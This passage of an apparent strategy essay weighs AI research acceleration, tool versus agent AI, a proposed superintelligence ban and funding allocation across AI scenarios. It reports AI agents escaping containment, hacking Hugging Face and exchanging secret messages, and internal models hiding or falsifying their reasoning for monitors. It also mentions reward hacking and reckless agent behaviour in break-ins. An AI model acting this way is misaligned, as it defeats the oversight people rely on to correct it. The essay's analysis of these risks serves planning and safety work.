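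These gains are fast, but people still have a lot to do. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. Planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast.

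The evidence for a larger effect comes from Anthropic's models, which METR found to be improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR calls this guess substantially uncertain. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

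Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the rate of progress:

1. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. AI research speeds up only the methods, so they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
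3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more labour. Her very uncertain estimate for today is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra warns that if such gains compound, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

That extrapolation deserves much less weight than the measured acceleration. A tenfold speed-up implies that agents have cut the time research takes people by about 90%, and OpenAI's success rates seem inconsistent with that. Anthropic may be ahead, and success rates do not measure time saved, but people are also poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

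Two years is therefore a sensible case to plan for, though not a forecast. If OpenAI's success rates on day-long tasks stall through 2027, or if people still direct most of the research after March 2028, the estimate should lengthen, and slow diffusion would then start to matter.

### Models that stay inside the company

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer think the models can be released safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

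The sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Public evidence supports some of the account, though. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions it trains in ordinary research.

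Withholding a model delays wide deployment, which may protect the public from misuse. It doesn't delay the laboratory's work on a stronger model, and may even speed it up if staff use the withheld model to help. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A planner who took fewer releases as a sign that AI was slowing down would be wrong, because development inside laboratories could be continuing at the same pace or faster.

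Internal models also limit what outsiders can know about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could describe progress as steady apart from one large jump. That description no longer fits once the internal models are included.

### What makes extra time useful

Time helps alignment research most when researchers have capable systems to study. The methods that both camps endorsed in Asterisk include reading a model's written reasoning, examining its internal workings, and supervising work that people can't easily check. Researchers can practise all of these on weak models, but they learn more from systems that can already plan, hack and keep working for days.

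Alignment researchers can use visible failures to decide where to look. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved in a misaligned way in the four break-ins, discounting evidence that the systems around them were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

This diagnosis is useful because recklessness and deception need different remedies. Telling a model that it is in a simulation is evidently not an adequate safeguard. Testing whether a model stops when evidence contradicts its instructions would have been more relevant to these cases than a lie detector. The fake identities in the UK tests suggest that researchers need to work on deception too. Anthropic was assessing its own models, so independent researchers should check its conclusions. Still, nobody could have learned this from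 an agent too weak to carry out a break-in.

Developers can also act on such lessons quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training, hardened its training environments, and expanded its monitoring. It now asks for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

More researchers would also help, since early warnings are useful only if people are ready to investigate them, but training researchers takes years. Someone who enters the field now could contribute for most of a 15-year period but might barely be productive before a 2-year period ends.

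AI could make up for some of that shortage. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will also be an automated alignment researcher. But AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs without crashing. Newsroom America notes that developers struggle to apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Alignment has many problems of that kind. For example, a model that gives honest answers in a test might be honest or might have learned to recognise tests.

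AI may therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research. If it made capability research twice as fast and alignment research 1.2 times as fast, two calendar years would bring what used to be four years of capability progress but only 2.4 years of alignment progress. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

### What makes it useless

Extra years do little for alignment if developers use them for something else. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building AI systems that their researchers can only "nudge" towards better behaviour (Fortune, 2026). Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits before safety.

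The companies have sometimes accepted delays. Anthropic says it postponed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and OpenAI's new safety requirements could slow its releases. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules, which suggests he doesn't think one company's restraint is enough.

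Secrecy also wastes time, because researchers outside a company can't study a model or a failure they don't know about. Anthropic explained that its redactions from METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Openness does carry that risk, since a rival that learned Anthropic's methods might reach dangerous systems sooner. The risk is much smaller for reports of misbehaviour, which describe what went wrong and reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

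The hardest problems may appear only in more capable systems. Reinforcement learning rewards cheating whenever it raises the score, and more capable models are better at cheating. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Researchers would have learned little about how to catch this from years of studying models that could not do it.

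For such problems, the useful time starts when the fault first appears. If a new form of deception shows up eighteen months from now and irreversible harm becomes possible at two years, researchers have six months to study it in real systems, however slowly AI spreads. Developers can prepare for unknown faults by treating every system as possibly misaligned and limiting its access, as both camps recommended in Asterisk. They disagree about how long that will work. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can manage the effects of deploying AI, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects them to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

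## Deciding whether to try to change the order

The estimate that general agents have a 75% chance of coming first is a forecast, but people might also be able to influence the order. A planner who fears that agents will arrive before anyone is ready for them could try to develop useful tools sooner or delay the agents. Both plans assume that AI can provide broad capabilities without general agents, at least for a while.

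### Broad ability from many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could become generally capable without any single system needing broad goals. Its model, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from the way people already develop AI, which is by automating their own work one task at a time. One system might prepare training data while others search for better designs or test the results. These systems speed up the production of new ones. Eventually a customer who needs an unfamiliar job done can have the development services build a tool for it. Together, the services then have general ability because they can supply any service, including the development of new ones.

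Agents still exist in this model, but only as products. A company might order one to manage a warehouse, but AI progress would not depend on it. In the older picture, a single agent improves itself until it far exceeds its makers. Drexler expects research to accelerate just as fast through many separate systems, without a self-improving agent. By the time anyone built one, the world would probably have superintelligent services that could help contain it.

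Drexler uses translation as his example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translation system can draw on enormous knowledge of the world, but its task is only to translate the text it is given.

In 2023 Drexler clarified that he had never meant to dismiss the danger from agents. He wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably, even in a world of AI services. Large language models had also surprised him, because he had expected specialised systems and instead one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought and that people would probably build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online comment that cites his clarification, adds that anyone who can build aligned general systems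 could probably build misaligned agents by the same methods.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after working out which action would best achieve some aim. A tool shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps lists routes for a driver, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will keep turning tools into agents, because agents are more profitable and learn better.

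AI systems that work without human checks earn more because people are slow. Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check saves only a tenth of the time. If a better system does the job in six minutes, the check takes up 91% of the total time, and dropping it makes the process eleven times faster. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the system improves.

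Human checks can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. According to Branwen, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

The argument about learning is that a system that can act can choose what to learn from. It can pick the most informative data, decide how much computing to use on a question, and run an experiment when existing data don't answer it. Experimenters who adjust their design as results come in can do 50% better than those who divide their effort evenly from the start. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough training it should perform at least as well as a tool.

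This argument shows only that agents can perform better. A hospital may still prefer a slightly worse system whose mistakes a doctor can stop, and Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the switch to agents.

Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor AI research without approving every step. He also thinks competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI, as opposed to tactical ones. His view is plausible for medicine, where most people would accept a delay of weeks while experts checked a plan for curing cancer, but much less so for high-speed trading or missile defence, where the side that waits for a person to decide loses.

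### What the market has chosen since 2025

Branwen's commercial prediction has held up well. Aguirre (2025) noted in March of that year, in *Keep the Future Human*, that AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that developers make their systems act more independently because users want it and it makes business sense.

People still mostly use these agents as Drexler's model describes, for limited tasks and with frequent help. But a firm that wants a narrow service now usually rents a general model that could do much more, so the resulting service economy is built on the systems closest to becoming general agents.

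The attack on Hugging Face raises a more serious problem, because giving the agents a limited task did not limit what they did to finish it. OpenAI had given its agents an assignment in a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand of them escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face for answers that would let them complete it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, adds that the agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent AI systems from colluding if the systems have different roles and knowledge and keep no memory of past exchanges, but these agents had a shared message board.

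An economy of AI services can therefore at most come before general agents, so a planner should not expect it to prevent them from arriving.

### Forethought's case for changing the order

Forethought argues that the order of arrival alone could make a difference. It considers the silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous because superintelligence would appear before people had AI tools for coordinating or for reliably automating safety research. If that path is fairly likely but not inevitable, people might avoid it by speeding up kinds of AI that contribute little to superintelligence. They could also hasten or delay the adoption of existing technologies. Changing the relative speed of technologies in this way is called differential development.

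People can also improve an early change without altering when it happens. They might write laws for near-human agents before firms employ them in large numbers, or find ways to measure which AI advisers deserve trust. Forethought thinks today's planners have an advantage with the first change, because only people alive now can prepare for it and they can predict its effects better than those of later changes. People in the future can work on the later changes, probably with more researchers and a great deal of automated labour. Forethought also cautions that small changes tend to come before large ones and that some later challenges need preparation years ahead.

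Forethought argues that if everyone focused on AGI because it matters most, they would be betting on something close to the silent intelligence explosion. The bet might be justified if AGI came too fast for other technologies to spread, or if each person's work counted for more in that scenario because few others were prepared for it. Forethought accepts that a person has more influence where few others are working, but it sees extra leverage on other paths too, and thinks people are often poorly placed to help in a sudden explosion. It doesn't call the bet clearly wrong, but it suspects that the scenario gets too much attention because a world like today's is easier to picture.

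Forethought's answer about speed is weaker now than when it was published in December 2025. AI has become much better at long tasks while the economy has changed little, as someone focused on AGI would have predicted. Forethought's point that technology rarely advances in large jumps is also less reassuring now, because even smooth progress at the current pace leaves little time for anything else to spread. If laboratory systems could cause irreversible harm in two years, a tool that needs five years to reach its users will come too late.

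Some tools need far fewer users than that. A negotiation tool could affect decisions about superintelligence if a few hundred people in AI companies and governments relied on it. So the argument that a few fast adopters are enough to make AI dangerous is also a reason to think the right tools could help in time.

### Three ways to act

A planner could fund helpful tools, support AI systems that cannot act on their own, or back a legal ban. These approaches affect the order differently and need very different people to cooperate.

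| Approach | Effect on helpful tools | Effect on general agents | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in defensive and epistemic tools | Earlier | Little, or slightly earlier | A funder, a capable team and the first users |
| Build non-agentic systems | Earlier, if the systems work | None, unless buyers or laws favour the alternative | Developers and buyers, plus governments if there are to be limits on agents |
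| Prohibit superintelligence | Possibly later, if they depend on the most advanced models | Later, if the ban reaches every leading developer | Congress, the president and eventually rival governments |

### Investing in defensive and epistemic tools

Defensive tools protect against particular attacks. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true, predict the results of decisions and reach agreements. Anyone trying to speed up narrow tools has to choose them carefully, because surveillance software and drone swarms are also narrow tools, and speeding up their development would make a transformation-first world worse.

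This approach is the most feasible because it doesn't require anyone to pass a law. A foundation can pay a team to build a forecasting service and persuade a ministry to try it. The hard part is getting officials to trust the tool enough to change a decision because of it. Forethought therefore recommends work on measuring which tools are reliable.

Epistemic tools could also do harm even if all their answers were accurate. A reader of Lizka's post about the Forethought article warned that governments might get these tools before the public does. An authoritarian government could then use its better strategic insight to make its hold on power permanent, and might never reveal that it had the technology. Another commenter noted that coordination tools could help a small group collude against everyone else.

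The same commenter suggested that wide access to good tools would be a partial defence, because checking whether a proposal would concentrate power is often easier than inventing one that would not. But the public cannot check a plan that is kept secret. A funder can reduce the danger by making grants conditional on giving legislatures, courts and opposition parties access to the tools.

Post-quantum encryption was spreading before AI weakened older encryption methods, but work on epistemic tools is at a much earlier stage. Lizka told the first reader that the Forethought group had been thinking about these questions, but less than the questions deserved.

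### Building systems that do not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than a single confident answer. The system would have no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to study a problem, and developers could use it to check an agent's proposed actions and block any with too high an estimated probability of harm. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

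Aguirre proposes a looser boundary. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from combining all three. His "Tool AI" could have any of these properties, but not all three. A highly intelligent system that could only design proteins would qualify, and so might an assistant with broad knowledge that acted only with approval. He thinks such tools could deliver the medical and scientific benefits people hope to get from AGI.

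Both proposals have the weakness that a person can turn a tool into an agent by giving it the ability to carry out actions. This follows from Karnofsky's distinction, in which removing that ability turns an agent into a tool. A system that can accurately predict the effects of any action provides most of what a capable planner needs. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the action that would best achieve a goal and carries it out. The developer can prevent this by controlling access, but that protection would disappear if the model leaked.

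Aguirre wants governments to prevent it by law. He would have them:

- track the computing power that developers use to train and run AI;
- set hard caps on both, with controls built into the chips to help enforce them;
- hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and shield safer designs from that liability;
- require the strongest safety guarantees from the most dangerous systems.

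He considers this practical because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But a fixed cap would gradually weaken as better methods get more capability from the same computing power, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. Protection from liability could also encourage developers to divide an agent into several components and call each one a tool. Whoever controls the caps could be tempted to exempt their own projects, which would concentrate power.

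Without such laws, non-agentic systems have to compete with agents on speed and price and, going by Branwen's arguments, would often lose. They have better prospects where the buyer, such as a safety inspector or a court, wants a judgement rather than an action. Congress has not enacted Aguirre's limits, and he identified political and social will as the key thing missing.

For a planner, the most promising use of a Scientist AI is probably as a check on agents. In that role, it could be useful even if agents came first, and its builders would not have to persuade anyone to give up agents.

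### Prohibiting superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the full bill on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

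How a ban would affect the order depends on how it defines the AI it covers. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which would have covered general agents. The bill itself, as the Associated Press describes it in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), sets a higher threshold and covers AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

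But the bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and it lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that one is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design biological weapons. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason argues that, by that description, the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have.

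The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying such systems, and it expressly covers deployment inside a company. This breadth is an advantage for someone worried about an intelligence explosion, because a law that regulated only public releases would miss the models that developers keep for their own research. The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to past promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each said at some point that they would pause or halt development if their systems outpaced their safeguards.

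The same breadth could do harm. A ban on possessing deceptive systems could stop independent researchers from studying deception unless the new department made exceptions. Stopping advanced general models would also delay the defensive and epistemic tools that depend on them. If chips and methods kept improving during a pause, developers could make several years' progress in a few months once it ended.

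A ban in one country could also change who builds general agents without delaying them much. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban as going too far, but he supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years. The bill does direct the United States to seek international agreements. Some people in the industry think such an agreement should come before any mandatory domestic pause. Waiting for an agreement would avoid giving a rival the lead, but a country that has already paused can negotiate more credibly than one still racing.

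The bill has not become law. In September the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), Sanders renewed his call for a ban in a Senate speech in early December and will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has described AI as a race the United States must win, could veto this one.

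Public opinion is more favourable. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. But people oppose data centres for many reasons, so these votes do not show that they want a ban on superintelligence.

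Narrower proposals may have better prospects. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* in September that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and thought it might attract some Republicans.

A ban on self-improvement would affect the order differently from the full bill. General agents could still come first, but the ban would be intended to keep them from setting off an intelligence explosion, so that slow diffusion could still matter. Deciding what to forbid would be difficult because developers already use coding agents for much of their research, and the same agents write ordinary software for customers. Reason notes that the Sanders and Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines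 it. Inspectors would probably need access to a company's internal records to tell when agents had gone from assisting research to automating it.

### A test for individual projects

Most planners will decide on a particular grant or product long before they can influence a law. They can estimate its effect on the order with a subtraction:

effect on the order = months by which the project brings the preferred technology forward − months by which it brings general agents forward

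Each figure compares what happens with the project to what happens without it. The preferred technology counts as having arrived only when the people who need it are using it, not when a prototype works. The values in these examples are illustrative.

| Project | Preferred technology earlier by | General agents earlier by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that checks officials' briefings, built on an existing model | 9 months | 0.1 months | +8.9 |
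| The same tool, if a company would soon have built it anyway | 2 months | 0.1 months | +1.9 |
| An agent for running any kind of research, intended for alignment | 6 months | 8 months | −2 |

The research agent fails despite its purpose, because whatever makes it good at alignment research would also help a developer build its successor.

A positive result does not guarantee that the order will change. Suppose general agents are 24 months away and the briefing tool would reach officials in 40 months. If the project brings the tool forward to 31 months, general agents still arrive first. But officials would have to deal with them without the tool for about 7 months instead of 16, which may justify funding the project.

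A project can also pass this test and still do harm. If it brought a defensive tool forward by 12 months and general agents forward by 4, the net effect would be +8 months. But if alignment researchers would otherwise have had only two years before general agents arrived, they would lose a sixth of that time. The planner should therefore set a separate limit on how far a project may bring general agents forward, however much it speeds up the defensive tool.

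Buying access to existing models is unlikely to exceed that limit. In early 2025, Aguirre put annual investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $10 million contract would add less than a hundredth of one percent. New ideas can matter far more than money, because a team that works out how to keep an agent reliable for a week, or builds a large set of automatically graded long tasks, may give every developer something it lacked. Before funding such work, the planner can ask whether a leading AI company would want the team's methods or data for training its next model. If so, the project should go ahead only if the team can keep them private or do the job without them.

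## Dividing money and people between the orders

A planner who has decided which projects are safe to fund must still decide how much money and staff to give each scenario. Weighting each scenario by its probability and its leverage is better than backing only the most likely one. Leverage is how much good a given amount of effort does if that scenario occurs. Backing only the most likely scenario would leave nothing for the others, even though effort might do more good in one of them.

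### The weighting rule

weight = probability × leverage

The right way to turn weights into budget shares depends on how fast returns diminish. With linear returns, every dollar does as much good as the one before it, so all the money should go to the scenario with the largest weight. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $2 million to $4 million.

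If returns are logarithmic, the best split gives each scenario a share of the budget proportional to its weight. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) proves this for a fixed budget divided among several goals. The good done by the last dollar in a scenario is proportional to the scenario's weight divided by the money already there. Moving money from a scenario where this ratio is lower to one where it is higher therefore does more good, until the ratios are equal, which happens only when spending is proportional to weight.

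| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Weight | Share | Share if tools first has leverage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools first | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 19% | 42% |
| Agents first, slow diffusion | 45% | 1 | 0.45 | 35% | 25% |
| Agents first, rapid self-improvement | 30% | 2 | 0.60 | 46% | 33% |

These numbers are illustrative. They keep the earlier example's 75% for agents coming first and split it between the two agent-first worlds. The last column could suit a planner with unusually good opportunities in biosecurity or surveillance law. Raising the leverage for tools first from 1 to 3 more than doubles its share.

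The assumption about returns matters about as much. Economists often describe diminishing returns with a number η (eta), where the good done by an extra dollar is proportional to spending raised to the power −η. Each order's best share is then proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/η. Logarithmic returns have an η of 1, and square-root returns, which diminish more slowly, have an η of 0.5. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats grantmaking as logarithmic by default but in 2021 used an η of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell.

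| Returns | Tools first | Agents first, slow diffusion | Agents first, rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 19% | 35% | 46% |
| Square root | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| GiveWell's curve | 6% | 30% | 64% |
| Linear | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The case for logarithmic returns rests partly on an essay Cotton-Barratt wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that such returns are typical of fields with many dissimilar problems, because researchers solve the cheapest problems first and the costs of the rest differ by orders of magnitude. If he is right, a field whose funding grows exponentially should make linear progress. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has roughly followed this pattern.

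Cotton-Barratt's theory fits less well at the start of a field, when returns may be higher. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. Much of AI safety is new, so a planner might reasonably concentrate money somewhat more than the logarithmic rule suggests.

### Money from other funders

The shares above are for a single funder. With several funders, the shares should apply to everyone's combined spending, including what others will spend later but still in time to matter. Chiani (2010), in *How to use our talents based on Information Theory*, calls the solution for logarithmic returns "water-filling", because new resources go to the places furthest below their target level.

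Suppose other funders will spend $10 million on tools first, $10 million on slow diffusion and $60 million on rapid self-improvement, and a planner has $20 million to add. Rapid self-improvement should get about $46 million of the combined $100 million. Other funders will already give it more than that, so the planner adds nothing. That leaves $40 million for the other two scenarios. Split according to their weights, this is about $14.3 million for tools first and $25.7 million for slow diffusion. The planner therefore adds $4.3 million to tools first and $15.7 million to slow diffusion, even though rapid self-improvement has the largest weight.

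A planner who does this calculation shouldn't also raise a scenario's leverage to account for neglect by others. The calculation already includes their low spending, so counting the neglect twice would send that scenario too much money.

### Projects that help in every scenario

Some projects are useful whichever milestone comes first. Suppose one is a fraction f as effective in each scenario as a project designed for that scenario alone. Before returns diminish, its value is f times the sum of the weights, or 1.30f in the example. The best specialised project is worth 0.60. The general project wins if

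f > 0.60 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 46%

This threshold always equals the share of the heaviest scenario, so it falls to 42% when tools first has a leverage of 3. It falls further, to a third, once the planner has divided the budget according to the logarithmic rule, because an extra dollar then does equal expected good in each of the three scenarios. A general project that is mediocre in every scenario can therefore do more expected good than a specialised project that excels in one, though the planner should check that the general project would help in all three.

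### Preparing for a fast takeoff while trying to avoid one

An older argument is for putting extra effort into the scenario that leaves the least time. In an article for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last days, weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades.

They expected a slow takeoff to produce much more safety work than a fast one. Researchers could study the systems they had to control, which might make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also have time to spread, and the total amount of work might grow to hundreds of times what people had done before. Extra research today would make little difference to such a large total, but it could be a substantial part of the work available in a fast takeoff. They therefore advised safety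 researchers to prepare mainly for a fast takeoff.

Their advice for strategy was the opposite. Because a slow takeoff would get so much more safety work, people should try to make one more likely. Their example of how the two aims can conflict was AI modelled closely on the human brain. Such a system might be hard to understand, which would be terrible in a fast takeoff. But it might also be hard for the system to improve itself, so developing AI this way could make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would overlook that benefit.

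The weighting rule has the same blind spot, because it treats the probabilities as fixed. The value of a project that changes them needs a separate estimate:

value of steering = change in probability × difference in value between the two scenarios

A planner should therefore judge a proposal to slow self-improvement by how much it lowers the chance of that scenario, as well as by how much it helps if the scenario happens.

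The research advice depends on a fast takeoff being neglected. In the $100 million example, other funders had already spent more on rapid self-improvement than its weight justified, so the advice no longer applied. The advice would also fail if alignment work didn't help until a large amount of it had been done. One reply to this concern, in the discussion below the article, was that nobody's estimate of the difficulty is robust enough to justify more than a modest adjustment.

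### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Leverage also depends on what happens after a success. Preventing an AI takeover does less good if a dictator is then likely to seize power anyway. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

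trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They estimate the value of a future without AI takeover on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future and 0 is a takeover. Each multiplies four probabilities: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in power, and avoiding serious failures in how people reflect on and combine their values.

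| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme power concentration, Taylor | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding extreme power concentration, MacAskill | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Value of the future, Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future, MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both rate 2035 highest. Coups are one reason earlier scenarios are worse. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive advantage over its rivals, and a 22% risk of a coup if it has one. Together, these imply about a 19% chance that a tiny group takes control there. She gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage and a 50% chance of extreme power concentration if it has one, which adds 5%. Subtracting the 24% total from 100% gives her figure of 76%.

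The risk of a coup in the United States falls to 10% in the 2035 scenario and 7% in the 2045 scenario, because slower progress gives institutions more warning. But China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 30% and then 50%, which cancels the improvement by 2045. In MacAskill's figures, the American risk is 10% to 20%, depending on the year.

The estimates are rough. Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which still leaves 2035 ahead. MacAskill and Taylor write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the short timeline first. They care more about the lesson that a planner should consider both the chance of success and its value.

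### Different advice for researchers and funders

The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one by Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times by MacAskill's. If the two dates are equally likely, someone trying to prevent takeover should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by at least 1.29 times as much as in 2035 by Taylor's numbers, or 1.54 times by MacAskill's.

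MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet that condition. If AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, there won't be time to train many new people, so those who already understand the problem are scarce. They think funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A longer period leaves time to start organisations and perhaps to pay for large amounts of work by AI systems that people can control.

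Money can also grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. That growth isn't guaranteed, because the community could instead shrink or lose its money.

A planner can reflect this difference by giving staff and money separate leverage values. If staff had a leverage of 3 under rapid self-improvement and 1 in the other scenarios, the planner would use the example's probabilities to assign 56% of staff to rapid self-improvement, 28% to slow diffusion and 16% to tools first. If money had a leverage of 1 in every scenario, its shares would equal the probabilities, and rapid self-improvement would get only 30%. An organisation could therefore assign most of its experienced researchers to one scenario and most of its grants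 to the others.

For work on trajectory impact, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for 2045. They think people are more likely to avoid takeover on a longer timeline, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. They aren't sure whether such improvements become easier or harder to make.

### A date is not an order

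A timeline gives the year in which AI reaches some ability, but the order also depends on how much AI has changed the economy by then. If general agents arrived in 2045, the order would still be agent-first if firms and governments had barely adopted AI. Economic transformation could come first even if agents arrived early, provided AI tools had spread unexpectedly fast.

Some of the dated scenarios in the Forethought note still match one of the orders. In the 2027 scenario, AI adoption outside software is limited and better software drives an intelligence explosion, as in the agent-first world with rapid self-improvement. The 2045 scenario is close to the tools-first order, since AI has become part of most of the economy before it automates AI research. The 2035 scenario could fit either order, because today's AI would have had about a decade to spread, but nobody knows how far it would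 get.

The agent-first world with slow diffusion, the most likely in the example, does not match any of the three, so a planner has to estimate its leverage separately. The advice for 2027 fits this world best if dangerous systems could soon appear inside a laboratory; otherwise, the advice for longer timelines fits best.

The argument about China depends only on dates, not the order. Chinese companies need years to develop their own advanced chips, whether or not hospitals and offices are adopting AI in the meantime. It would therefore be a mistake to value a tools-first world less just because China does better in the 2045 scenario. Slower takeoff is more relevant to the order. It gives institutions more warning, and they would benefit further if they already had good AI tools.

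### Hedging without betting everything on an early arrival

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord recommends planning for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has an earlier median, but his 80% range for AI that matches top experts extends from 2027 to beyond 2050.

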